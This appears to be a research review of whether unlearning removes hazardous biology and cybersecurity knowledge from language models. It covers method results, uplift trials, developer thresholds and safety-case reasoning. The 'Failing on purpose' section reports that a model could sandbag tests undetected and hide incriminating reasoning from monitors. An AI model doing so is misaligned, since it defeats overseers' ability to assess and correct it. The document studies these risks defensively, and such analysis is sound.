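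Combining hazard and usefulness in one score doesn't rank unlearning methods the same way on every model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* multiplies forgetting by retained general knowledge, with both corrected for guessing. On Mistral-7B, RMU scored 0.40 and Adaptive RMU scored 0. On Llama3.1-8B, Adaptive RMU scored slightly higher than RMU, at 0.32 to 0.29, and RMU did no better than the model without any unlearning.

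### Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes REX, a method that changes a model's structure to try to make removal last. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. The paper uses three models, two with 256 experts per layer and one with 128. In all three, the router picks eight experts for each token.

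REX first counts how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference between the two counts. It scales the originals down to 30–70% of their strength because they would otherwise compete with the copies.

The model then trains on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can update only the copies and the router. On general text, the router cannot use the copies, so the original experts process it without them and gradually lose the hazardous knowledge they are no longer trained on. Two further losses train the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and keep other tokens away from them. In biology, the copies' share of the routing weight on hazardous text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. In four of the six settings, the copies received no training, so the separation came from changes to the router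 and the original experts.

The developer can then delete the copies. Jin and colleagues also run a light round of RMU on the remaining experts afterward. Before the usual instruction training, they put the copies back, train the whole model, and delete the copies again for the public release. Trusted users can receive the full version.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three models, each in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with RMU and eight other methods. The table gives WMDP scores in per cent before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instruction data with the life-science portions removed. The last column shows whichever of the eight other methods had the lowest score before fine-tuning, excluding those that wrecked the model.

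| Setting | Original | REX | RMU | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 32.4 → 42.8 | 44.1 → 78.3 | PDU 47.8 → 81.8 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 37.4 → 82.0 | PDU 54.8 → 82.7 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 33.6 → 41.3 | 29.2 → 60.8 | Gradient difference 28.6 → 77.4 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.2 → 27.3 | 27.5 → 40.6 | NPO 41.9 → 49.4 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 26.3 → 29.8 | 35.7 → 51.2 | PDU 27.8 → 40.1 |
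| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 29.4 → 34.0 | 26.8 → 35.7 | PDU 25.1 → 35.5 |

Before fine-tuning, REX had the lowest score in three of the six settings and was within five points of the lowest in the others. After fine-tuning, it had the lowest score in all six. On Gemma 4 in biology, the order of the three methods reversed. Gradient difference went from the lowest score to the highest. NPO, which had removed much less before fine-tuning, ended lower than gradient difference, at 67.8%.

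REX lowered Qwen3.5's biology score by 50.8 points. After fine-tuning, the score was still 40.4 points below the original, so about 80% of the reduction remained. With RMU, about 13% of the reduction remained.

This advantage depends on who does the fine-tuning. In these comparisons, REX's removable experts were in place during fine-tuning and absorbed much of what the model learned about the hazardous subject. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts. Jin and colleagues tested this case as a control by fine-tuning the model after deleting the experts. The biology scores rose to 63.0% for Qwen3.5, 64.6% for Intern-S2 and 55.7% for Gemma 4. In cybersecurity, all three models ended at about 36%, which on Gemma 4 is no better than RMU.

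The control also helps to separate removal from suppression. Deleting the experts without the RMU step left biology scores of 62.9% for Qwen3.5 and 64.3% for Intern-S2, almost exactly the scores that the finished models returned to after the control fine-tuning. On those two models, ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU step and left only the effect of the deletion. The choice of experts mattered in Intern-S2, where deleting the same number at random barely changed the score. But the deletion lowered scores by only about 20 points from more than 80, and none of the fine-tuning used the hazardous text that an attacker would use.

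### What legitimate users lose

Average scores greatly understate the loss in subjects related to the removed knowledge. After REX removed hazardous biology, Qwen3.5's overall MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Its score on the ten biology and health subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its combined score on all other subjects fell by less than three points. Intern-S2 and Gemma 4 also lost more than 20 points in biology and health. Instruction training restored about six to nine points, so a medical student using the public version would still notice the difference.

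Removing hazardous cybersecurity knowledge did similar harm to computer-science knowledge. Scores on four computer-science subjects fell by 23 points for Qwen3.5, 15 for Intern-S2 and 22 for Gemma 4. People who defend networks need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and the damage may also reach questions that have nothing to do with attacks. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes how unlearned models can start to give bad answers when a prompt contains words from the forget set. An analyst may therefore get a worse reply to a harmless question if it mentions a type of malware.

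The useful abilities a model loses depend on the target as well as the method. After circuit breaking, a model may be unable to summarise a virology paper for a biologist, while a model trained on filtered data can do so if given the paper. TAR made models more resistant to tampering but worse at ordinary conversation, and SpecDef would also hinder a hospital that wants to adapt a model to its own records.

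Developers also have to use more computation, which may mean higher prices or later releases for users. Filtering adds very little computation if a developer is going to train a model anyway. For a model that already exists, filtering requires training again from scratch, which took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips for each of the fairly small models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. Lee and colleagues' distillation method saves only part of that computation. REX needs much less, using about 273 million training tokens to separate biology in Qwen3.5, roughly one two-thousandth of the number O'Brien and colleagues used for each model.

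### Knowing when to stop

Some loss is unavoidable, because a model that never read about virology would also know less about neighbouring subjects. With parity as the target, the developer can see how much loss to expect. Suppose a model scores 85% on college biology, a never-exposed version scores 75%, and the unlearned model scores 60%. Ten of the 25 lost points come from not knowing the hazardous subject. The other 15 come from damage done by the unlearning method, which the developer can try to repair without restoring more hazardous knowledge than the never-exposed version has.

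A chance-level target gives no such figure. If the hazard score is stuck at 34%, the developer has a reason to keep pushing it down, even if a never-exposed model would score 34% too. In that case, any further drop has to come from damaging the model's ability to read material on the subject or take the test. The target sets no limit on how much knowledge of neighbouring biology can be lost for a lower score. Where researchers count scores below the 25% expected by chance as better still, the developer has a reason to continue even after reaching chance.

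Testing for parity can also reveal that a model has lost too little related knowledge. When Jin and colleagues applied only their RMU step to Intern-S2, its hazardous biology score fell from 83.4% to 33.3%, while its score in the biology and health subjects fell only from 88.7% to 85.8%. By the usual standards this is an excellent result, but after ordinary fine-tuning the hazardous biology score was back at 81.0%. Comparison with a never-exposed Intern-S2 might have shown in advance that such a small loss in the related subjects was suspicious, but nobody has trained one. For the same reason, nobody can say how much of the 20-point loss under REX was necessary.

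## How far does reaching a target reduce misuse?

Unlearning prevents an attack only if the attacker needs the removed knowledge and cannot get it elsewhere. Most attackers can also use textbooks, search engines and other models, so a developer can meet a target and still prevent very few attacks.

### Counting prevented attacks

For each type of attacker, the expected number of successful attacks that unlearning prevents is the number of attempts, n, multiplied by the fall in their chance of success:

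prevented = n × (p_original − p_unlearned)

The fall has several parts:

p_original − p_unlearned = (m − b) × k × (1 − r) × (1 − s)

Here b is the chance of success with ordinary sources alone, and m is the chance with the original model as well. The difference, m − b, is the model's uplift. Only a share of the uplift, k, comes from the knowledge that unlearning removes, because a model that has lost its knowledge of virology can still plan a project and explain a paper. The probability that an attacker restores the knowledge by retraining or tampering with the model is r. An attacker who can't restore it switches to another, equally useful model with probability s.

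The table applies the formula to biological attacks over ten years, for a model with published weights. All the inputs are invented to show how the calculation works.

| | Novices | Skilled small groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts (n) | 1,000 | 20 | 5 |
| Chance with ordinary sources (b) | 0.10% | 5% | 60% |
| Chance with the original model (m) | 0.14% | 7% | 61% |
| Share of uplift from the removed knowledge (k) | 50% | 50% | 20% |
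| Chance of recovering the knowledge (r) | 10% | 70% | 99% |
| Chance of switching models (s) | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Extra successes due to the original model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Successes that unlearning prevents | 0.09 | 0.012 | 0.00001 |

With these numbers, the original model adds as many successful attacks by small groups as by novices, but unlearning prevents over seven times as many attacks by novices as by small groups. A method that cut small groups' chance of recovering the unlearned knowledge from 70% to 10% would triple the number of their attacks prevented, to 0.036, and leave the number for novices unchanged. If 95% of novices and small groups could switch to an equally good model, the total number of attacks prevented would fall from about 0.10 to 0.012.

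The formula counts successful attacks, not deaths. If a small group's attack killed ten times as many people as a novice's, preventing 0.012 small-group attacks would save slightly more lives than preventing 0.09 novice attacks. The formula also assumes a fixed number of attempts, although a helpful model might lead more people to try.

### From a test score to a working attack

Hazard tests measure a model's knowledge, but the formula requires the effect of that knowledge on a person's chance of success. Li and colleagues say they showed empirically that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. Their evidence is that Zephyr-7B's scores on the 122 withheld biology questions were close to its scores on the public ones, both before and after RMU.

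This result links scores on two multiple-choice tests and doesn't measure what people did with the model. It also covers only one model and one unlearning method, RMU. RMU disturbs a model's activations on hazardous biology in general, so it would probably lower both scores even if the two sets of questions drew on different facts. A stronger check would compare WMDP scores with people's success at practical tasks, across many models.

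Li and colleagues also treat a low score as more informative than a high one. Trials with human participants support their point that a high-scoring model may give an attacker little help. Their confidence in low scores is less well supported, because a model may have suppressed the knowledge without losing it, or may get it from the user.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices with hazardous kinds of laboratory work. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet but no language models. The companies' safety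 classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy. Participants received no protocol and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

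The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%). Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after basic pipetting into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

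The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The same gain on each of three independent tasks would nearly triple the chance of finishing all three, but they estimated that language models made finishing the core sequence only 1.32 times as likely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

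The result also limits how much unlearning could have achieved with these models. The comparison group had no model at all, so the trial measured the effect of removing the model entirely. If the true ratio is 1.42, removing the model would cut success on a typical task by about 30%. The cut would be 62% at the top of the interval and zero at the bottom. Unlearning should achieve a smaller cut, because an unlearned model would still be useful for some things, unless its wrong answers mislead people.

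The clearest gain was in cell culture, a routine technique that vaccine researchers also need, so a precise unlearning method should preserve a model's ability to help with it. Much of the uplift for novices may therefore come from knowledge that nobody intends to remove, which would make k small.

### Was hands-on skill the obstacle?

A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks casts doubt on one reading of the trial, which is that facts matter little to novices because they lack the practical skill, or tacit knowledge, to use them. If that reading is correct, unlearning would prevent few attacks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports the analysis, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND carried out on the DNA assembly task.

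In that task, participants had to choose the right fragments from a bank of 17 before starting lab work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 model users who requested materials as having asked for the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) made the right product, so most seemed to have failed in the lab. But many had requested several fragments, including wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong fragments, and another four used the wrong assembly method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

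Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed in the laboratory anyway. People who chose correctly were probably also more careful, so 41% is likely too high for the whole group. Still, about half the group attempted something that could not have worked, often after bad advice from the models.

This partly supports unlearning, since it shows that wrong answers from a model can stop a novice. However, participants could give the model the fragments' sequences. The task therefore depended more on analysing those sequences than on recalling hazardous facts, so a model with no knowledge of virology might do it just as well.

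Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. If so, the estimate of 1.42 is already out of date, and there is more uplift for unlearning to remove.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak also warn against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse. They argue, based on their years in laboratories, that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. In the trial, more than half of the novices without models learned to culture cells within eight weeks, which fits their argument, at least for that skill.

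### Larger gains at a computer

Models helped novices much more with tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little biology experience on eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the sets without models, and the novices with models did better than them on three.

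Few people took part. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models, and another 47 did the programming tasks. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so some novices evidently failed to ask for the best answers or recognise them. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

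In the trial with computer tasks, which resemble the tests researchers use to measure unlearning, a model's knowledge made a large difference. In the laboratory trial, the difference was small and uncertain. A developer who lowers a model's score on written biology questions therefore can't assume a similar reduction in what a novice could make.

Neither trial included an unlearned model, and no published trial appears to have compared one with its original. This comparison would measure (m − b) × k directly. It would also need many more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

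7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If unlearning halved completion of the core sequence from 5.2% to 2.6%, the trial would need about 870 people per group. Detecting a difference as large as the one in cell culture would take about 200. Computer tasks would be a cheaper place to start, with an open-weight model and an unlearned copy of it.

The evidence is also almost entirely about novices. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for new study designs to measure uplift for experts, and expects these studies to be much harder to run. It adds that nobody knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects outside the laboratory. No trial result comparable to the one for novices exists for the skilled small group in the table.

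### When the attacker supplies the facts

An attacker who can paste a fact into the prompt doesn't need the model to have stored it. In O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test, filtered models answered well when given the abstract of the relevant paper, and no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. An attacker with the weights can therefore get any of these models to use facts the attacker supplies.

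O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the passage could read it, so the model would add little. This fits their own test well, because they had instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract in front of them.

It is less convincing for harder work, such as reconciling several papers or finding out why an experiment failed. In the computer trial, both groups could search the internet, yet the group with models was about four times as accurate, so access to sources was clearly not enough. Those models also had biological knowledge, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from that knowledge and how much from their ability to interpret sources. For one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave the participants the key paper at the start, and they think this probably reduced the advantage of having a model.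 Comparing novices who have a filtered model and a search engine with novices who have only the search engine would separate the two effects.

How well the reply holds also depends on the attacker. A skilled group knows which papers to look for and can read them without much help. A novice would gain more from an explanation but may not know what to search for. If the model can search the web, it can find the passage for the novice, so removing the facts from its weights achieves less.

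A company that keeps its weights private can make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could serve a filtered model to everyone and connect the model to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users. This works only if the company checks who its customers are.

### Facts in biology and skills in cybersecurity

Removing facts should do more to prevent biological attacks than cyberattacks. A biological procedure can depend on details that are hard to guess, such as which strain or modification to use. Testing a guess takes days of laboratory work, so an attacker who guesses wrong may run out of time, materials or patience.

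In cybersecurity, much of the danger comes from general programming ability. Li and colleagues say that finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it is often the hardest part of an attack, and can take years for a valuable target. Many of their questions therefore test whether a model can reason about source code, machine instructions and network data. Programmers use the same abilities to fix bugs, so a developer can't remove this hazard without damaging the model for everyone who writes software.

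Missing facts are also easier to replace. The manuals for common attack tools are online, and a model can read them when it needs them. If the model gets a detail wrong, the program usually fails within seconds, and the error message helps the model correct it. Li and colleagues point out that once someone has packaged an exploit into a tool, people with much less skill can use it. Those people may not need a model's knowledge at all.

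These differences make k smaller in the formula. If only 10% of the uplift came from removable knowledge instead of 50%, the table's figure for novices would fall from 0.09 to 0.018 prevented attacks. The contrast has exceptions, since biology also requires general reasoning, as the DNA fragment task shows, and a single fact about a flaw in widely used software could be very dangerous until someone fixes the flaw. No experiment has measured k in either field.

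*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* groups biological agents, chemical synthesis and cyberattack techniques together as hazardous knowledge and applies the same standard of forgetting to all three. That standard does not distinguish between forgetting a fact and losing a skill. For cyberattacks, restricting access to the most capable models probably prevents more misuse than removing knowledge from the models that everyone can use.

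### Switching to another model

An attacker who finds one model unhelpful can try another. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tended to lag six to twelve months behind closed ones. They cited studies from 2024, so the gap may have changed since. Their estimate also describes general capability, and the gap in knowledge of weapons may be different.

If the estimate is roughly right, a company that removes hazardous knowledge from its leading closed model delays attackers by six to twelve months. After that, they can download a model of similar ability that still has the knowledge. The delay may be worth having because it gives governments and DNA suppliers time to prepare. By the same estimate, open-weight models comparable to those in the laboratory trial would have appeared between about the end of 2025 and mid-2026. Anyone can run such a model without safety classifiers,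 which is how the models were run in the trial.

For a developer that publishes its weights, the benefit of reaching a target depends on what others have published. Suppose four open-weight models are equally capable and three of their developers use a perfect unlearning method. An attacker who knows about the fourth model loses nothing. Until the fourth developer does the same, the other three prevent attacks only by people who don't think to switch. Even after that, copies of the older versions, which nobody can recall, remain in circulation.

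Unlearning prevents the most misuse when the model is much better in the hazardous field than any available substitute. The same amount of forgetting in a mediocre model might prevent almost none, however well that model scores on the unlearning tests.

Attackers may also use models other than chatbots. According to the Greek news site enikos.gr, a *New York Times* analysis found that systems trained directly on DNA and genomes are more dangerous than today's chatbots. Some of these systems can already design genomes for viable viruses that have never existed in nature. Making a chatbot unlearn virology papers does not affect these systems.

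### Which target matters for which attacker

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* classifies attackers by their access to the model. The survey considers suppression sufficient against casual attempts to extract information through prompts, but calls for "true forgetting" of hazardous knowledge because some attackers will have the weights. It uses "true forgetting" to mean retraining equivalence, which can leave most of a model's knowledge of virology in place. Attackers' access alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a target.

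A novice who uses a chat service can't access the model's weights to retrain it, so it hardly matters how easily further training could restore the hazardous knowledge. Against this attacker, a low hazard score is useful if it stays low when people reword their questions, supply documents or use known jailbreaks.

Publishing the weights changes this even for novices, because one skilled person can retrain the model and post the result online for everyone else to use without expertise. The table's figures are for attackers who work alone. If somebody shares a retrained copy and 90% of novices can find it, the number of attacks prevented among them falls from 0.09 to 0.01. The difficulty of relearning and tamper resistance therefore matter for novices too, and the relevant difficulty is the one faced by the most capable person willing to share the result.

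The difficulty of relearning matters most for a small, skilled group, provided that switching to another model would be harder. A few hundred dollars of chip rental is unlikely to stop such a group, but the difficulty of finding accurate hazardous text might. This is a reason to prefer methods that remove knowledge over methods that only make training unstable. Tamper resistance also matters if the tests measure knowledge and not just refusals.

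Parity with a never-exposed model shows how much of the hazardous training a method has undone, which helps a developer estimate k. Parity prevents misuse only if the never-exposed model is too weak to help. Of the five targets, only a capability threshold directly concerns m, the chance of success with the model, so it is the most relevant to the calculation. It is also the hardest to measure.

Reaching any of these targets would probably do little to prevent misuse by a state, which can employ virologists, collect its own data and train its own models. States may still find commercial models useful. The report on enikos.gr describes requests to Anthropic's models about pathogens that appeared to come from foreign state laboratories. It also quotes the synthetic biologist Drew Endy, who considers the net effect of such models on current biological risk relatively limited. If a state depends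 on a company's model, the company would hinder it more by watching for such requests and closing the accounts than by removing facts the state's scientists already know.

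## Can unlearning support a claim that a model stays below a danger threshold?

A capability threshold is the point at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards. Unlearning might keep a model below that point in one field, such as biology, while it keeps improving in others. A low score on a hazard test is not enough to support a claim that the model is below the threshold, because developers define their thresholds mostly by what someone could do with the model's help.

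### How developers define their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels in each field, High and Critical. It requires strong safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development as well for models at the Critical level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones.

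| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone with tools | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or making a regulated or novel one without human intervention |
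| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Anyone running cyber operations | Automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Anyone who can give the model a goal | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and deploying it |
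| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Work that would otherwise need one of a few world-leading specialists |

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of such weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and it also defines the ones for misuse by how much a model helps an attacker.

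OpenAI uses test scores only as indicators of whether a model has reached a threshold. It chooses in advance a score on automated tests that would suggest the model has done so. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the results. If the model scores below that level, the group may conclude that it is below the threshold, or may ask for deeper evidence such as expert assessments or laboratory studies.

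Because OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, its biology threshold doesn't move when better models become available to everyone. A model can therefore be above the threshold and still add nothing to what an attacker could already download. Under a separate rule, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk by making the change.

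Unlearning suits some of these thresholds much better than others. Removing facts about known pathogens might keep a model below the thresholds for novices. An expert developing a new agent would rely more on the model's ability to reason from general biology. Both of OpenAI's cybersecurity levels also concern a skill rather than a set of facts.

### Lost capability or guarded capability

OpenAI's framework lists unlearning as a possible safeguard for models that have already reached the High level. Its examples include "unlearning or training-data filtering to erase specific risk-enabling knowledge", alongside refusal training and resistance to jailbreaks. These safeguards would all support the claim that malicious users can't get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI would test that claim with expert and automated attacks, and record how many resources a successful attack takes.

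OpenAI has also stopped checking safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now calls flawed. A developer who applies RMU, reruns WMDP and announces that the model has fallen below a threshold would be taking much the same approach.

It matters whether unlearning counts as a safeguard or as a loss of capability. If a developer applies unlearning to a finished model at the High level in biology, the original weights still exist and the developer has to protect them from theft. At the Critical level, the developer would already have needed safeguards during development, before there was a finished model to unlearn from. Data filtering avoids both problems, because no version of the model with the hazardous knowledge exists unless the developer trains one for trusted users.

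OpenAI's rules for derived models also favour filtering over unlearning. If OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or quantizes a model that was below the High level, the result ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. No similar rule covers a model derived by unlearning from one above that level, so it would presumably need its own full assessment.

Anthropic's recommendations give unlearning a larger possible role. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that frontier developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. It expects this to require precautions against theft, and either restrictions on the model's behaviour or quick detection of misuse. For novel weapons, the argument also has to cover well-resourced attackers who modify stolen weights. Showing that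 the removed knowledge is hard to relearn would be useful evidence there, since that difficulty would limit what a thief could do with the unlearned copy.

### The steps of an inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can rest on an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous task, even when its capabilities are fully elicited. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) discusses such arguments, and Goemans and colleagues published a template for cybersecurity inability arguments the same year. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new procedures.

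The argument has four steps:

1. **Coverage.** The developer's threat models include every plausible way in which the model could help cause the harm.
2. **Proxy tasks.** Nobody can ask test subjects to build a weapon, so the developer chooses safer tasks. A model that fails these tasks could not give the help described in the threat models.
3. **Elicitation.** The testers tried at least as hard, and with methods at least as good, as the attackers would.
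4. **Margin.** The model still failed the tasks, and by enough to allow for errors in the tests.

An unlearned model needs another step, because it once had the capability:

5. **Durability.** Attackers can't restore the capability with the skill, data and money available to them.

Because every step has to hold, small doubts add up. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the five steps and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the doubts are related, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. To be at least 90% confident in the conclusion however the doubts are related, the developer would need to be 98% sure of every step. If a step fails, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe.

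The other targets for unlearning provide evidence for some of these steps.

| Step | Main evidence | Targets that help |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Expert analysis of the routes to harm | None |
| Proxy tasks | Trials of what people achieve with and without a model | None |
| Elicitation | Strong prompts, tools and fine-tuning | Tamper resistance |
| Margin | Scores on the proxy tasks after elicitation | Chance-level score and parity with a never-exposed model |
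| Durability | Attempts to bring the capability back | Relearning cost and tamper resistance |

A chance-level score on WMDP helps show that a model is safely below the threshold only if the threat depends on the facts that WMDP covers. Parity can provide more support if the developer has a model of the same size that was never exposed to the hazardous knowledge, but no one has such a reference for a frontier model. If tests show that the reference model is below the threshold even after an attack, and the unlearned model is just as hard to teach, the result also applies to the unlearned model.

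No target for unlearning helps with coverage, and unlearning can make coverage harder. Barez and colleagues warn that removing one chemical synthesis from a model could lead it to make harmful substances from other materials by another route. A proxy task based on the removed synthesis would miss this, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the capability.

### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

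Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested the elicitation step directly. Its researchers (Wallace et al., 2025) fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and gave the model a web browser while training it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in breaking into computer systems.

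In both fields, the resulting model did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the High level. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with other open-weight models and concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available to the public, but would not advance it substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

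The comparison with o3 substitutes for a measurement of uplift. It costs much less than a trial with human participants, but any mistake in the judgement about o3 would also affect the judgement about gpt-oss. The comparison with other open models supports the claim that attackers could switch to another model that is almost as good. This is a reason to expect little extra harm from the release, but it can't show that the model is below a threshold defined by the tools of 2021.

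The test was a strong form of elicitation. Few attackers in 2025 could match OpenAI's training methods or computing power, and the attack combined fine-tuning with web access. The attack also tested durability, since an attacker would try to restore any missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The test's weakness is that attackers' methods keep improving after the release.

Data filtering contributed little to the case for releasing gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues tried one form of filtering on the model and found it ineffective. OpenAI's claim was based on the model's performance after an attack, so it didn't depend on whether a filter had worked.

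This result seems to conflict with the success of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Casper and colleagues suggest that the effect of filtering may depend on how developers do it, though they find precise comparisons difficult because developers publish so little about their filters. In their reading of the research so far, filtering can make safeguards more durable when it removes text on a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes only text on a niche topic. If so, a developer who filters narrowly to preserve a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects may lose the durability that an inability argument needs.

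### Weak elicitation

A developer can wrongly conclude that a model lacks a capability because its testers used the model badly. To avoid this, OpenAI tests with the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model plan, use tools and check its work. If it intends to release the weights, it also fine-tunes the model. Even then, it treats the results of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

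Developers have fallen short of this standard. In a review from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which testers let the model try N times and count the best attempt. Anthropic saw little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps.

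Leaving out best-of-N can make a large difference. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. This helps an attacker only if they can tell which attempt succeeded. Checking is quick for a computer exploit and slow for a laboratory procedure, so for the same success rate per attempt, a developer needs a wider margin below the danger threshold in cybersecurity than in biology.

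Extra effort can also raise a model's abilities well above those its developer advertised. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a few examples and longer reasoning together did this without a large new training run. They say that researchers poorly understand such untapped abilities in open-weight models. An unlearned model may retain both the suppressed knowledge and abilities that its developer never managed to elicit from the original.

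### Failing on purpose

A model can also score badly because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework covers both the ability and the inclination to sandbag. If a model does so, OpenAI's testers have to either elicit its real performance or assume a cautious upper bound on what it could have scored.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's most capable broadly released model, could strategically underperform on tests without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. It was also less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. They are evidence that Astra can sandbag when instructed to, but not that it does so of its own accord.

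A tester who sees only a low score can't distinguish sandbagging from suppression, because in both cases the knowledge is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger's test, which fine-tunes a model on some facts and asks about others, could help detect either, because the fine-tuning rewards correct answers regardless of why the earlier ones were wrong. Here too, though, failing to recover any knowledge is only weak evidence that it is gone.

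For an unlearned model, the obvious choice for OpenAI's cautious upper bound is the original model's score before unlearning. A developer who suspects sandbagging and cannot overcome it would then have to assume that unlearning achieved nothing. The claim is easier to defend for a filtered model, because testers can estimate what the model could know from its training data.

### Tools that arrive later

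Whether a model stays below a danger threshold also depends on what people connect it to. OpenAI's Critical level for biology includes a model that could complete the whole process of making a threat when connected to tools and laboratory equipment. The same weights could therefore cross the threshold later as the equipment improves.

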